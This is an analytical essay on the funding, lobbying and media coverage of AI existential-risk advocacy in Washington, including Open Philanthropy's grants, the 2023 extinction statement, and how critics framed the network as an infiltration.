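AIPI raises the most serious question about openness. By October it had met two dozen lawmakers and was planning to lobby formally, and news outlets including Axios and Vox had used its research and polls. Colson admitted that he had anonymous donors, but a lawmaker had no way to find out whether any of them owned shares in an AI company. Someone could, however, trace IAPS's funding to Open Philanthropy.

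The polls themselves seem fairly reliable. Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023) reports that in AIPI's first survey, which YouGov conducted with more than 1,000 people, 72 percent of Americans wanted to slow down AI and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The conservative pollsters who tested the China argument had no obvious reason to help Colson, and they also found a large majority for limits. In 2026, AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

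Matsakis cited only one unnamed person for the claim that IAPS had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. Few outsiders could have checked it by comparing the groups' work, because IAPS had begun publishing only about three weeks earlier. Bordelon's recording from RAND was far stronger evidence.

### Two nonprofits register to lobby

The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first federal lobbyists in late 2023. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024), published in Politico on 23 February, reported that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backed.

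Bordelon called this an escalation, writing that organisations focused on AI's existential threat had until then tended to "operate under the radar" by funding congressional staff and think tanks. Registering also made the groups easier to watch, because registered lobbying organisations must regularly report their spending and the subjects they raise.

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for "high-risk" systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics repeated Raji's argument about licences, calling the lobbying a smokescreen to head off competition. They also said it would head off regulation, which makes little sense for a group that wanted officials to be able to stop AI projects, unless the critics meant regulation of other harms. Congress has limited time, and a hearing on extinction may take the place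 of one on discrimination or lost jobs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, replied that the risks of AI "remain neglected".

Each of these nonprofits spent about as much on lobbying in its first quarter as OpenAI did in an average quarter of 2023. OpenAI's lobbying cost $380,000 that year, or $95,000 a quarter on average, according to a later article by the Center for AI Policy, which was itself a party to the dispute. But OpenAI was only beginning to hire lobbyists then, and it spent $1.13 million in 2024.

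According to the same article, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, spent nearly $20 million on lobbying from 2023 until some time after the end of 2024. That is roughly $2 million a quarter, ten times what the two nonprofits spent together. The nonprofits lobbied only on AI, while Microsoft's total covers many subjects, and lobbying reports do not divide the cost between them.

Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI in 2023. Some worked for several clients, and counting each lobbyist once per client gives a total of 3,410, up from 1,552 in 2022. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023. A report on its data, reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali, lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the civil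 rights group NAACP, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among the first-time lobbyists on AI. These totals are a poor measure of how hard anyone lobbied, because they count a company that mentioned AI once in a meeting about something else the same as a group that lobbied only on AI.

Critics of the network could still point to an imbalance in staff. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, from December 2023, quoted one who said of funding for AI fellows and staff that "the money is overwhelmingly lopsided", which may well have been right. The companies had the advantage in registered lobbying, so each side could describe itself as outspent, depending on which kind of influence it counted.

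The following year, the companies were winning the argument in Congress. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* names the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch as part of the campaign, along with IBM, Meta and their allies. It also describes a change in Ted Lieu, the California congressman who had signed the extinction statement and said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. As co-chair of the House AI task force, Lieu now said that fear was not enough to justify a law. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he told Politico. The lobbyists may have influenced him, but the one-sentence statement he had signed did not answer his question.

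### Political committees and content creators in 2026

Both sides have since spent far more than they did in 2023. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the AI industry, had $100 million to spend, a fifth of what Weiss-Blatt counted for the whole field of AI risk over nine years. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician seeking Jerrold Nadler's seat in Congress and the author of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores had been far from leading the race, and the attack helped his campaign.

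The money on the other side is harder to count. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that donors around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups that do not name their donors, and AI safety organisations. The New York Post quoted this figure alongside one of $5.9 billion for the donors' total spending. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a response on the blog Pixel Envy, called the newspaper's account deceptive.

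These figures are unreliable measures of AI campaigning. The $5.9 billion probably includes grants for global health and farm animals. The $611 million combines research grants with gifts to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, and people give to candidates for many reasons. It isn't comparable to the $100 million of Leading the Future, which exists to influence elections. A fair comparison would treat political committees and research separately.

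Safety groups also pay for persuasion outside elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they were recruiting content creators, including people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change. At a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley, creators got advice on how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. The organisers were open about the purpose, but their openness at the event doesn't inform people who only watch the videos. If a creator takes a group's money and presents the warning as a private worry, without naming the funder in the video, that is astroturfing.

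## Who organised the extinction statement, and what studies of the network found

The extinction statement reached far more people than any of these surveys or billboards. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, had received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy in the preceding seven months. Critics could therefore claim that the warning itself was coordinated, as well as the policy work in London and Washington. The strongest version of that claim would be that the network or its funder produced the signatories' opinions as well as collecting their names.

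### From Krueger's idea to 350 signatures

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who was at Cambridge in 2023, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement, and he repeats the claim in a memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. The Campaign for AI Safety congratulated both him and the Center for AI Safety when Sunak took up existential risk, which fits his account. "Initiated" could mean that he proposed the idea or wrote the sentence.

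Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement went first to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google. It then went to several of the leading AI companies, where some employees signed it. Roose's source for this sequence was presumably Hendrycks, the centre's director, whom he had interviewed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. Roose's account describes the companies joining an effort that academics had begun. It does not suggest that executives drafted the statement or could veto it, but only the early drafts and emails would settle that.

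Hendrycks told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. That description fits Altman poorly, since he had told a Senate subcommittee earlier the same month that the technology could "go quite wrong". It may fit less prominent employees better. Hendrycks also said that people, even within AI, wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

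The organisers wanted to correct that belief by creating what the Center for AI Safety called "common knowledge", so that each worried expert would know about the others. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a field fear extinction, but each will say so publicly only if at least 20 colleagues do the same. If all of them think they are nearly alone, nobody speaks. If an organiser collects 30 names in private and publishes them on one day, the other ten then feel free to speak too, even though nobody has changed their mind.

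This method requires coordination, and it can produce signatures that are weak evidence of what the signers believe. Someone who sees Hinton's name on a draft may sign out of respect for him without thinking hard about the wording. Readers cannot distinguish that signature from one by a person who has worried about the risk for ten years.

The centre was open about wanting to change the debate. It announced the letter in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction* on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, and wrote that it hoped to bring extinction "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. Some readers criticised how the letter was handled. One complained that no new signatures had appeared since at least the day before the launch, that an acquaintance now found the organisers untrustworthy, and that this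 was the second such effort to fail at accepting and verifying signatures. A helper replied that a team was checking names as fast as it could and had published new ones since the launch.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The largest grant came six months before the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records it as $5.16 million for general support and describes the centre's work as technical research and field-building to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Field-building means recruiting and training people for a new area of research. Three smaller grants followed within a year.

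| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A fellowship for philosophers, a research workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

A recipient of general support decides how to spend it, so Open Philanthropy probably paid for some of the staff time that went into the statement. None of these grants was for producing it, however. The April grant is the most suggestive because of its date and description. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) adds "advocacy" to research and field-building in its account of the centre's work. The funder therefore knew a month before the statement that it was supporting an advocacy group, and it may also have known about the statement.

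In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had "contributed to increased awareness of the associated risks", and mentioned the headlines the centre had made. Grant-makers like to claim credit for their grantees' successes, so if anything this overstates the funder's part. Critics can still fairly cite the review, because in it Open Philanthropy counted public attention to AI risk among the successes of its funding.

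By then Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing. Its *Center for AI Safety* (2023) describes the October payment, an exit grant, as enough for about a year of operations and gives no reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation* records another exit grant, of $423,500, to a policy group. A funder directing a campaign would be unlikely to drop the organisation behind its greatest success five months later. But Open Philanthropy may have disliked something the centre did, or expected other donors to take over, so the exit is only modest evidence that it was not directing a campaign.

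### What the signatories already believed

Krueger feared that AI could cause extinction before Open Philanthropy took up the subject, which by Berger's account was only around 2016. In 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and concluded that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, when he had thought it would take at least a century. He started a master's degree in Montreal the next year, partly to find out why experts weren't worried, and found that most had hardly considered the question. If Open Philanthropy later funded any of his research, it was supporting an opinion he already held.

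Bengio, who supervised Krueger's master's degree, did change his mind. Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Bengio blamed concern about AI on people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio also played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the research group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter. Krueger objected by email, and the discussion that followed ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Eight years later, Bengio signed both 2023 warnings.

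This is Krueger's own recollection, though he reproduces the email that started the argument. He may have helped to change Bengio's mind, and so may ChatGPT. In that sense, a member of the network probably did influence an important signatory, by arguing for years with Bengio, his supervisor. Academics usually persuade each other this way, and Krueger had no money to offer.

Hinton's main financial tie was to Google, which was racing to build the technology he warned about. He said he left the company to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Google might have preferred him to stay quiet, so his former salary does little to explain his warning.

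Bruce Schneier, the security expert who later called the effective altruists "doomsayers", signed the statement but wrote two days after its release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

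In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories a "historic coalition" that had established the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Schneier had not meant to establish that, which is awkward for the organisers, and nobody knows how many others signed with a similar reading of the statement. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics whom Schneier quoted with approval, guessed that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. A commenter on LessWrong suggested asking all of the signatories to rate the probability of each danger on a list, which would have been far more informative than adding another hundred names.

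### What researchers have studied

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community around AI safety develops and spreads its ideas. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, they used the concept of an epistemic culture, meaning the shared habits by which a field decides what counts as knowledge. They traced the origins of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and then looked at four ways in which the community develops them and passes them on:

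- Online community-building, through career advice and web forums.
- Forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities.
- Research papers.
- Prize competitions.

Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre fit this description well. According to Good Ventures, the February 2023 grant paid for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and for a fellowship that brought philosophers into the field. A student might enter such a competition, ask for career advice, take a fellowship and then write papers that later students read. After a few years, many people would know each other and hold similar views without anyone needing to plan a common message.

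The study can therefore explain agreement within the network better than a count of grants can. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded, for the most part, parallel communities such as researchers who work on present-day harms. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which also have forums, prizes and a small group of funders. We also can't judge whether an idea is true from its history, because people learn both true and false ideas from their communities.

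Ahmed's public account has a harsher tone. The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and rooted largely in American hostility to China. Fear of China does not explain the extinction statement well, because professors at Chinese universities signed it, though it may explain some of the support for chip export controls. Krueger also told the Canadian committee that the main American argument against stopping, that China would build superintelligence anyway, was false.

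*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined arguments rather than people. The three researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 for papers about AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the researchers reviewed each paper, using a common list of questions about how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which social conditions it considered.

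They found a fragmented literature with many bold claims and little support for them. Some papers defined dangerous AI as sentient, and one author supposed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered the power of large technology companies, the infrastructure AI needs or the politics around it. This is useful criticism that anyone can check against the papers, and it supports the House Science Committee's complaint about weak research.

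Bareis and colleagues reviewed only peer-reviewed papers in English, and they acknowledged that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They therefore left out many of the texts in which people in the network make their case, so their findings have less to do with the network than it may seem. Krueger's argument to the Canadian committee, for instance, doesn't depend on sentience. He said that developers can give AI systems goals only approximately, and that a small error could lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. A reader might reject this argument for other reasons, but not because journal articles about machines that fear death are weak.

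The article's introduction also shows how easily an account of a network can include people who probably don't belong to it. Bareis and colleagues wrote that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen's firm had joined the campaign against strict rules for advanced AI, so he is an unlikely member of any coalition for that agenda.

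Anyone who maps this network has to decide who belongs to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argued that this conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field use the term. Under the simple definition, Deborah Raji's work on AI harms counts as AI safety, and the field includes some of its fiercest critics. If a researcher instead counts only people who discuss catastrophe on the same forums, the network will look united because of that choice.

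Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. A group like that can repeat a mistake for years because the people who would notice it are outside the group. This is a reason to examine the group's arguments more carefully, whether or not anyone coordinated them.

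These works study ideas, habits and definitions, and the funding totals from Weiss-Blatt and the Bull Moose Project measure money. None of them tests for joint planning. Roose's brief account of who saw the text first is better evidence on that question than a review of 81 papers.

### A pause, a job at xAI and open models

The signatories wanted very different things. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments should slow or pause AI development internationally, and that one way to stop superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He summed up the companies' plan as "roll the dice". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran three of those companies, had signed the same statement. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had signed it too. Two months before the statement,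 he had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

Hendrycks took a position somewhere between them. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he warned that the companies building the most powerful systems had no incentive to slow down or pause. A few weeks later he became safety adviser to one of them, xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that Hendrycks had predicted Musk's return to AI two years earlier but had not foreseen his own part in it. The appointment came too late to explain the statement, but it shows that he thought a critic of the race could usefully work with a company taking part in it, which many supporters of a pause would dispute.

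There was a similar split over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download and modify. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which had released its image generator this way, signed *Statement on AI Extinction*. The licences Jeff Alstott of RAND had proposed could have made open release of the most powerful models illegal.

These disagreements are evidence against a common political programme, since people who had agreed on what to ask of governments would be unlikely to ask for both a worldwide halt and a safety adviser at a new AI company. But they are weak evidence against joint planning of the statement itself, because Hendrycks chose a single sentence so that people who disagreed about everything else could sign it.

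The disagreement may have been useful, because a demand to destroy chip factories makes a licence look moderate. But that can happen without a plan, and the dispute is too old to have been staged for politicians. In his email to the Montreal group, written when the subject was still obscure, Krueger complained that the Future of Life Institute's research priorities lacked urgency. He suspected that the text had been softened on purpose "to gain wider support". If he was right, the organisers of such letters knew long before 2023 that a vaguer text gets more signatures.

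### Shared interest without an agreement

A vague statement also suits companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that AI executives could profit from the extinction story without planning anything together. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He began with a real case of joint planning, a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York where the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argued that AI companies instead draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

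Kayser-Bril wrote that the executives may have agreed on this story at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but "more likely, they saw the power" of it and used it. Each AI company would gain if lawmakers worried about future systems and left its current products alone, and each could work this out for itself. Two petrol stations on the same road can similarly keep their prices high without an agreement if each owner watches the other's sign.

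Some of the executives' behaviour fits this account. Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly retracted the threat. The extinction statement required much less of him than the law would have. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not specify the risks, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. Kayser-Bril added that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech that September and praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later.

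His account of the statement's origin is less accurate. He described it as a letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were signatories, and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised and published it. The center also wrote in its press release that it was "crucial" to address the harms AI was already causing, which would be odd if the statement were meant to distract from them. The incentive he describes also doesn't explain why Krueger or Hinton signed.

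Meta had at least as much reason as OpenAI to want lawmakers looking away from misinformation and discrimination, and it had nothing to lose by signing, but its leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear of extinction was mistaken. Commercial interest may have made it easy for Altman to sign, but to explain why LeCun refused, Kayser-Bril would also have to consider what each man believed about the technology.

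## How reports of funding became a reason to dismiss the warnings

Kayser-Bril could explain why executives might like the extinction story without settling whether it was true. Similarly, a reader who read that several groups in the network shared a donor could decide that their warnings needed no answer. Bordelon never drew that conclusion in Politico, but other outlets made his wording stronger, and some of his sources talked about the network in ways that made an answer seem unnecessary. This produced a delegitimizing frame, a way of telling a story that gives the audience a reason to dismiss speakers without examining what they say.

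### The October story in other outlets

Bordelon was fairly careful in describing the consequences of the Horizon fellows' work in his Politico article of 13 October 2023. He wrote that critics "fear" the network will divert Congress from other rules, and the line under the headline described the network as only "potentially" benefiting top AI companies.

Other outlets quickly picked up the story, and all of them added something that Bordelon had not reported. TYT (2023), a progressive online broadcaster, covered it the same day. Miguel (2023) retold it on 14 October in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* for The New American, a right-wing magazine, and Lazzaro covered it in her Fortune newsletter on 17 October. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, published its own version, as did the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism in *"Effective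 Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023).

| Outlet | What it added | What Politico had reported |
|---|---|---|
| TYT | A dozen fellows work "in key congressional offices" | More than a dozen fellows work in Congress, agencies and think tanks combined |
| The New American | "Deep-pocketed companies" pay to spread fear for the sake of "their bottom line" | A philanthropy pays, and critics fear that leading AI companies will benefit |
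| The New American | The fellows have been "strategically placed" | Horizon's director says it does not direct fellows to particular offices |
| Lazzaro | Open Philanthropy acts "covertly" and "quietly from the inside" | Two critics suspect that someone is hiding the ties |
| Lazzaro | "Commercial motives" | Open Philanthropy has ties to AI companies and denies any financial motive |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | The funder is "left-wing" | No political label |
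| Daily Caller News Foundation | The fellows work "to shift policy focus" to existential risk | The fellows have close ties to a network that wants this |
| Naked Capitalism | The network "infiltrates" Congress "to create" policies that favour Silicon Valley | Critics fear that such policies will result |

Lazzaro could have supported the word "covertly" by citing two of the critics in Bordelon's article. Skaggs suspected an attempt to mask the programme's ties, and Venkatasubramanian said, "It's all kind of hidden." But both were giving opinions, and Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. A VentureBeat reporter found more of the network in much the same way. *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* describes how the reporter read Politico's article on RAND, then searched Google and the Effective Altruism Forum.

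Lazzaro also wrote that "many" of Politico's sources had criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. Only Stretton was quoted calling it that, though Bordelon attributed a similar worry to Venkatasubramanian. Lazzaro left out the replies from Levine, Zwetsloot and Moskovitz. She cited instead the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times Open Philanthropy's first grant for the fellows. She was right that ordinary corporate lobbying is much larger. But because she discussed it alongside the fellowship and closed with a sentence about "commercial motives", readers would probably have taken the fellowship for corporate lobbying too.

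Miguel made the most important change by turning a possible effect into a motive. Raji had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy, by pushing for licences, could help lock in the biggest companies' advantages. Miguel wrote in The New American that Raji "contends" that Open Philanthropy is pushing for licences because they would lock in those advantages. People can debate the possible effect by looking at how licences work, but a reader who accepts the motive has little reason to go on to that debate.

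He also put the Center for AI Safety's grant at $5.2 billion, when Politico had reported $5.2 million. The larger figure is about fifteen times what Open Philanthropy had by then spent on all its AI risk work, by Matsakis' count. It was presumably a slip, but a reader who didn't check it would have greatly overestimated the funding of the centre that organised the extinction statement.

The Daily Caller News Foundation did better, printing Levine's statement that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy and asking both organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment. It also gave some evidence for the label "left-wing", citing records showing that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. But the label explains little about the fellowship, since two of the four senators the outlet named as hosts were Republicans.

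### "True believers" and a "deliberate distraction"

Bordelon himself thought most people in the network were sincere. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview published on 18 December, Schreckinger (2023) asked him whether these efforts were really altruistic or "just a fresh new guise for typical industry lobbying". He answered that he had put the question to "a ton of people" and did not think it was "an either/or". He said that even critics believed most of those in the network were "true believers" about existential risk.

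His main objection, which did not depend on anyone being dishonest, was that Open Philanthropy influenced research mainly by choosing the subject and had little need to dictate conclusions. As he understood it, the funder often gave money with few conditions beyond a subject to work on. He thought this was enough to make think tanks repeat each other, and that the money made it hard to get sceptics to speak on the record.

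He then asked why people were so fixated on these dangers if there was so little evidence. "One of the easy ways to explain it", he said, was that the money came from technology and that the focus on the end of civilisation was "a deliberate distraction" from privacy, bias and copyright. That does not fit what he had just said about true believers, because someone who honestly expects a catastrophe isn't talking about it to protect a company from copyright law.

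Both statements could be true if cynical executives were encouraging sincere researchers. Showing this would require evidence about the executives, such as an internal message, and Bordelon mentioned none. He may only have been repeating what critics had told him. Schreckinger edited and condensed the conversation, which could also have removed a qualification.

Bordelon first judged that there was too little evidence, then looked for a motive to explain the belief. If the evidence is weak, looking for a motive is reasonable. But a reader who has not examined the evidence may take the motive as proof that the evidence is weak, which makes the argument circular.

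### "Epic infiltration"

Twelve days later Politico published Bordelon's long article on the culture clash between effective altruists and Washington's policy experts. He wrote of "a small army", "prophets of the AI apocalypse" and an "almost messianic belief". He opened with Yudkowsky's argument that it would be worth risking nuclear war to stop malignant AI, then added that most effective altruists "aren't quite so militant".

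The article's best-known phrase, "It's an epic infiltration", came from a biosecurity researcher in Washington whom Bordelon did not name. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left the movement about five years earlier, also spoke of effective altruists "infiltrating" organisations. Near the end Bordelon used the word himself, writing that observers were surprised at how thoroughly effective altruists "have infiltrated key policy nodes".

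Infiltrating an organisation normally means getting into it without its members knowing whose side you are on. The word therefore implies concealment, which Bordelon had not established in October and still did not establish. Later writers dropped the quotation marks. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* uses the researcher's phrase as its own description of the funders. The headline of The Daily Beast's *The AI doomers have infiltrated Washington* presents the infiltration as fact. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter post, describes campaigners as infiltrating the political right.

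The "cult" claim was better attributed but had weaker evidence. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, used the word on the record. One of the signs she gave was that members go by three initials, as Bankman-Fried did with "SBF", but US presidents have also been known by theirs, including FDR, JFK and LBJ. Zach Graves, executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, said that the San Francisco Bay Area was "very susceptible to cults", which describes the region rather than the movement. Evidence that the movement punishes people who leave or disagree would be stronger, but Torres and the economist Robin Hanson had both left it and both criticised it on the record in the article.

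Bordelon also reported that young effective altruists shared a house in Northwest Washington before "fanning out" to think tanks, agencies and congressional offices, and that observers had noticed a tendency towards polyamory. The house is somewhat relevant to a reporter looking for joint planning, because housemates can easily agree on what to tell their employers. But many young people in Washington share houses because rents are high, and Bordelon did not report anything that the residents had planned.

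In October, Bordelon reported that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. This connected a named person at a funder with a named company, so readers could judge the conflict of interest. The passage on polyamory has no such relevance, because it names nobody and connects no funder to any decision. It mainly makes the people seem odd, which may make it easier for readers to think their warnings odd as well.

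### Sources who feared for their funding

Three or four of the article's sources spoke anonymously. The researcher who spoke of infiltration wanted to avoid "blowback from EA-linked funders". Another feared losing funding, and two biosecurity researchers feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations. Bordelon also wrote that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers had spoken to him.

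If the fear was justified, this charge is more serious than any about initials or houses. A field's largest funder often pays the people who know the field best, and the public loses their criticism if they keep quiet. Bordelon reported no case in which a funder had punished a critic, so readers could not tell how well founded the fear was. But a researcher with few other places to apply for money can reasonably be afraid without having been threatened.

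The same sources are also evidence that funding did not guarantee agreement. At least two of them worked for organisations with funding linked to effective altruism but saw little or no evidence that AI models would significantly raise biosecurity risks. In October Levine had told Politico that Open Philanthropy's grantees included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Some doubters spoke openly, including Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND. He criticised the movement in Barron's that December and afterwards told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its opposite, effective accelerationism, was "particularly helpful".

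One of the anonymous researchers complained that policy people had skipped "the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" Readers can check that criticism without knowing who made it, by looking for the research. But they have to take the word of people they cannot identify about the fear of retaliation, and they cannot tell whether those people have interests of their own, such as winning back grants for ordinary work on infectious disease.

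Connell gave the strongest evidence in the article, speaking under her own name about the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where she had recently worked. The center had extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She claimed that her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant neglecting other topics, and that they explicitly did so to secure future grants.

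The centre's spokesperson replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. The spokesperson also said that Open Philanthropy had not funded the centre to work on existential risks, and that the centre had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not pay for. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Open Philanthropy gave the centre its purpose. But Connell had talked about catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones, and the reply as printed does not address what managers told their staff. If she is right, the centre was adjusting its work to suit a donor. Emails or grant drafts could show whether it did.

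The framing had already affected how one safety researcher described his work. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology told Bordelon that he no longer wanted to call it "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now", and preferred "systems safety". He blamed effective altruists, who he said had taken over the subject.

### What Hammond and Berger answered

Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, as Graves did. Open Philanthropy has funded the foundation, whose staff evidently held quite different opinions of effective altruism. Hammond objected to Bordelon's phrase "believe this stuff", asking whether Bordelon meant believing "that pandemics can be bad" or that people were building "digital minds" that would become frighteningly powerful. Unlike most people in the article, he argued about whether the warnings were true.

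Hammond did not keep to this. He said of people who called talk of AI safety a distraction from present harms, "I think those people are full of it," and described them as "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists". His evidence was that "literally billions of dollars" had gone into left-wing politics on diversity over three years. This argument from funding is looser than Bordelon's, because Bordelon at least traced particular grants to particular organisations, while Hammond named no donor or activist. Even if Raji had taken money from a diversity programme, that would not change how accurate facial recognition is on dark skin.

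He made one argument on the substance, that claims about biased facial recognition rest on "cherry-picked examples". Researchers can check this by testing many systems on many faces. He also said Washington could deal with near-term and existential risks at the same time, and that the movement deserved credit for building a policy network when AI "wasn't on anyone's radar".

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy replied by email that it was a mistake to treat his group's interest in catastrophic risks as "a dismissal of all other research". People had once derided its work on pandemics as speculative, he wrote, "but as COVID emerged we wished we had done more sooner". He accepted that data on possible catastrophes is "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet". He also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and asked people to "weigh the arguments, not dismiss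 them".

The comparison with COVID shows that a warning can sound speculative and still be right, though many speculative warnings turn out wrong. It also makes the case for AI risk look slightly stronger than it is, because experts could draw on a record of severe pandemics but had no similar record of AI disasters. Berger's statement that "a broad set of experts" now recognised the risks was accurate, although Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation that collected many of their names.

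Bordelon noted that Berger's email was "peppered with supporting hyperlinks", but did not say what any of them supported. A few sentences on the linked material would have let readers do what Berger asked. They could then have compared that material with the view of many researchers in the article that there was little evidence of existential risk.

In January 2024, VentureBeat asked people outside the effective altruism movement for their views. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and he criticised effective altruists for believing they could put a number on the good they did. Cohere competed with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Frosst had an interest too. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, said that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists arrived, and that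 anyone who thought they were "somehow being duped" was wrong. Beall's company took no philanthropic money, but it sold AI education and testing to government.

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to assume that the push to protect model weights was "motivated purely by cynical business calculations". But he thought that talk of the end of the world makes every other risk seem insignificant, and he had seen little work from effective altruists on how the normal use of AI affects society and children.

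### When the origin of a claim matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source, but other chemists could test the structure, and their tests supported it.

Who funded a claim matters more when people have to take someone's word for it. Suppose the donor who believes in levees pays a hydrologist. If she publishes measurements of the river, anyone with a gauge can repeat them and ignore who funded her. But if she reports that she has inspected a levee and expects it to fail, and nobody else can inspect it, people have good reason to ask who paid her.

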